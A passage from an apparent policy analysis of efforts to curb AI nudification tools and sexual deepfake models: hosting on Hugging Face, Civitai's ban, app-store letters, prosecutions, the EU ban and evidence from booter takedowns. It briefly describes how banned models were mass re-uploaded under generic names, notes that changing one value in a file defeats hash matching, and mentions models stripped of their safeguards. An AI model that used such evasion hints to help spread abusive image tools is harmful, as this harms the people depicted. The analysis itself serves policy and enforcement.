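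AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the site for a week to find out what people wanted from such tools. It recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages, 73 per cent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved recognisable people.

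AI Forensics is too confident in calling the 73 per cent a lower bound on the grounds that it had not advertised its Spaces as sexual. Little-known Spaces may attract an unusually large share of sexual requests, because people whom the well-known services have refused have to keep looking, while someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any photo editor. The researchers collected no account details, to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether a few people had each sent dozens of different requests. A language model classified the requests, and people checked only some of them. It is also unclear how many pictures showed real people. The study is good evidence that many users try to misuse these tools, but it cannot show what share of all image editing on the site is abusive.

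WIRED reported that Hugging Face had not answered its questions about moderation, although some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after it contacted the company. According to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the company later responded, acknowledging a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and saying it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole site was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and requested answers by 20 August.

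The technical claim is plausible, because developers write their own code for each Space and a filter for one may not work on another. But a host can find dangerous tools without inspecting every request. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, and said it had found such Spaces on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could run a similar test on its most popular Spaces and tell the developers of any that fail the test to add a filter or leave the site.

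*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that, in response to the findings, France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. The Commission said it was examining the study, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

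Hugging Face's handling of adapters raises a more direct question under section 66K. In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. The company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that a year later one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for fake nudes of political figures, and most of the accounts identified in 2025 were still open. Section 66I was not yet in force. If a host received links like these today and removed half the files, it would keep the UK exemption only for the files it removed.

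### Civitai's ban and the copies

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 without an order from any court or regulator. 404 Media reports that payment processors had pressured the company, and that it deleted at least 50,000 models. Payment companies can act quickly because they don't have to prove an offence and the host cannot easily do without them. But nobody holds them accountable for mistakes, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might well have wanted for satire.

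Users organised to save the files before they disappeared, using software that uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 there, under generic names such as "Test model". That is at most about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, although other copies were probably stored elsewhere or on private computers. The ban therefore made many of the models harder to find, at least for casual users, without destroying them.

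The generic names make it easier for a host to say it did not know what the files were. But Civitai had published a hash of each model, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, whatever their names. Researchers had a list of the deleted models' hashes, and Hugging Face could have compared it with the hashes of its own files. Changing a single number in a file would defeat this check, but people who upload thousands of files in a hurry may not bother.

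Models with their safeguards removed are harder for a host to judge. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for hacking, but a model like Release C, the general-purpose model republished without its safeguards, is not necessarily designed for that. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. In October it removed one whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions remained. Removing models that advertise a criminal use is a sensible policy, but the company did not explain why it removed only that one.

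### Letters to the app stores

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Such a letter demands that a company stop doing something and usually threatens a lawsuit, but it is not a court order.

App stores have a harder time claiming ignorance than model hosts, because they review apps before listing them and often take a share of the sales. But a reviewer may see only an ordinary photo editor. The letters make it harder to claim ignorance about these 13 apps, and might also start the 30-day period that California's AB 621 gives companies whose services support deepfake pornography. The companies would probably rely on Section 230, and the city would point to the payments they processed.

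### Prosecutions so far

As of early December 2026, prosecutors in the UK, the EU and the US did not appear to have publicly announced a charge against anyone for supplying an image model or adapter as such, and there was no known conviction. This is weak evidence about whether the new offences will work, because section 66I was only five months old, the police guidance on it was newer, and the police may have had investigations they had not announced.

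The closest case is a French prosecution over images. In June 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office announced the arrest of a man suspected of running a website with more than 300,000 sexual deepfake images and 7,000 videos, showing 14,000 victims (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with running a platform that enables illegal transactions, which carries up to seven years in prison, and with complicity in distributing deepfakes. The court set his trial for 7 July. The site had been online since 2007, but police arrested him five weeks after the US Justice Department sent French prosecutors information from a seized server.

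The same office is investigating the social network X, whose offices it raided in February (Corbet, 2026). In May it opened a formal judicial investigation into suspected offences that include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM (Parquet de Paris, 2026). These charges also depend on images, so a prosecutor with only an adapter could not use them.

### The first days of the EU ban

When the ban began on 2 December, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, and they are not findings that anyone broke the law. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban itself.

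That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The figure comes from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The other site, which was apparently gone, was governed by Estonian law.

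This suggests that the threat of a fine was not enough to make most operators leave the market, despite months of warning. It is not evidence that the ban has failed, because no authority could have investigated and fined a company by the first afternoon. An operator with no office or money in the EU may ignore a fine. Authorities would then have to work through the app stores, search engines, payment companies and internet providers that connect the site with its customers.

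### Evidence from denial-of-service attacks

Police have already tried to shut down another market in cheap, harmful online services, the market for "booters". These websites flood a target with traffic for a fee, so a customer with no technical skill can knock a school or a rival gamer offline. Researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university group that collects data on online crime, have measured how the number of attacks changed after arrests and takedowns.

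In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues analysed five years of attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. A coordinated American operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Advertising also seemed to help. While British police ran search advertisements warning young people that booters were illegal, attacks on UK targets stopped growing, but attacks on US targets kept rising.

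*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Vu, Thomas and colleagues, studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for no more than about six weeks. A second wave a few months later had very little effect. Many of the seized sites soon returned under new addresses, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors.

Cutting attacks by a fifth for six weeks prevents about 2 per cent of a year's attacks, and cutting them by a third for ten weeks prevents about 6 per cent. Nudification websites resemble booters in that both sell a simple service that runs on the operator's machines. If a coordinated operation against the ten leading sites had the same effect, it would prevent roughly 10 to 30 million visits, assuming that traffic otherwise stayed at October's level. This is a very rough estimate, and many visits produce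 no image. But it suggests that authorities should expect to repeat such operations, and to get much less from one well-publicised trial.

The comparison is much weaker for people who release files. When police seize a booter, it stops working for all its customers, but if they arrest the person who published Release B, every downloaded copy still works and anyone who has one can upload it again. Hawkins and colleagues counted millions of downloads, so police have no realistic way to remove the existing copies.

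Prosecution could still affect what people release next. An adapter normally works only with the base model it was made for, or a close relative, so older adapters become less attractive as better base models appear, and somebody has to make new ones. If fewer people did, women whom no adapter yet depicts would benefit. Releasers may also be easier to deter than booter operators, because most earn almost nothing and have less reason to risk prison. But they may think they won't be caught. Hosts could cheaply test whether they respond to a warning at upload, similar to the police advertisements.

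### Anonymous and foreign releasers

An account name seldom identifies the person who released a model or adapter, but the host may also have their email address, payment details and the IP addresses they connected from. A careful person can disguise all of these, but many people make a mistake at some point, such as reusing an old username. Hosts do not keep connection records forever, so police need to ask the host to preserve them before it removes the page and closes the account.

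British police can get some of this evidence directly from American companies under an agreement between the two governments. The agreement covers offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so section 66I only just qualifies. But the UK cannot use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. For those suspects, the UK must make a slower request through the US authorities.

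The UK may be unable to extradite a foreign releaser whom police have identified. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and American law on supplying tools for making fake nudes of adults is mostly civil. Even if a court accepted that section 66I covered an American who uploaded a file from home, a US court would probably refuse extradition. Cases involving CSAM should become easier once EU countries make supplying these tools a crime under the new directive. For Release A, which depicts an adult, British police will mostly be limited to releasers who live in the UK or travel there.
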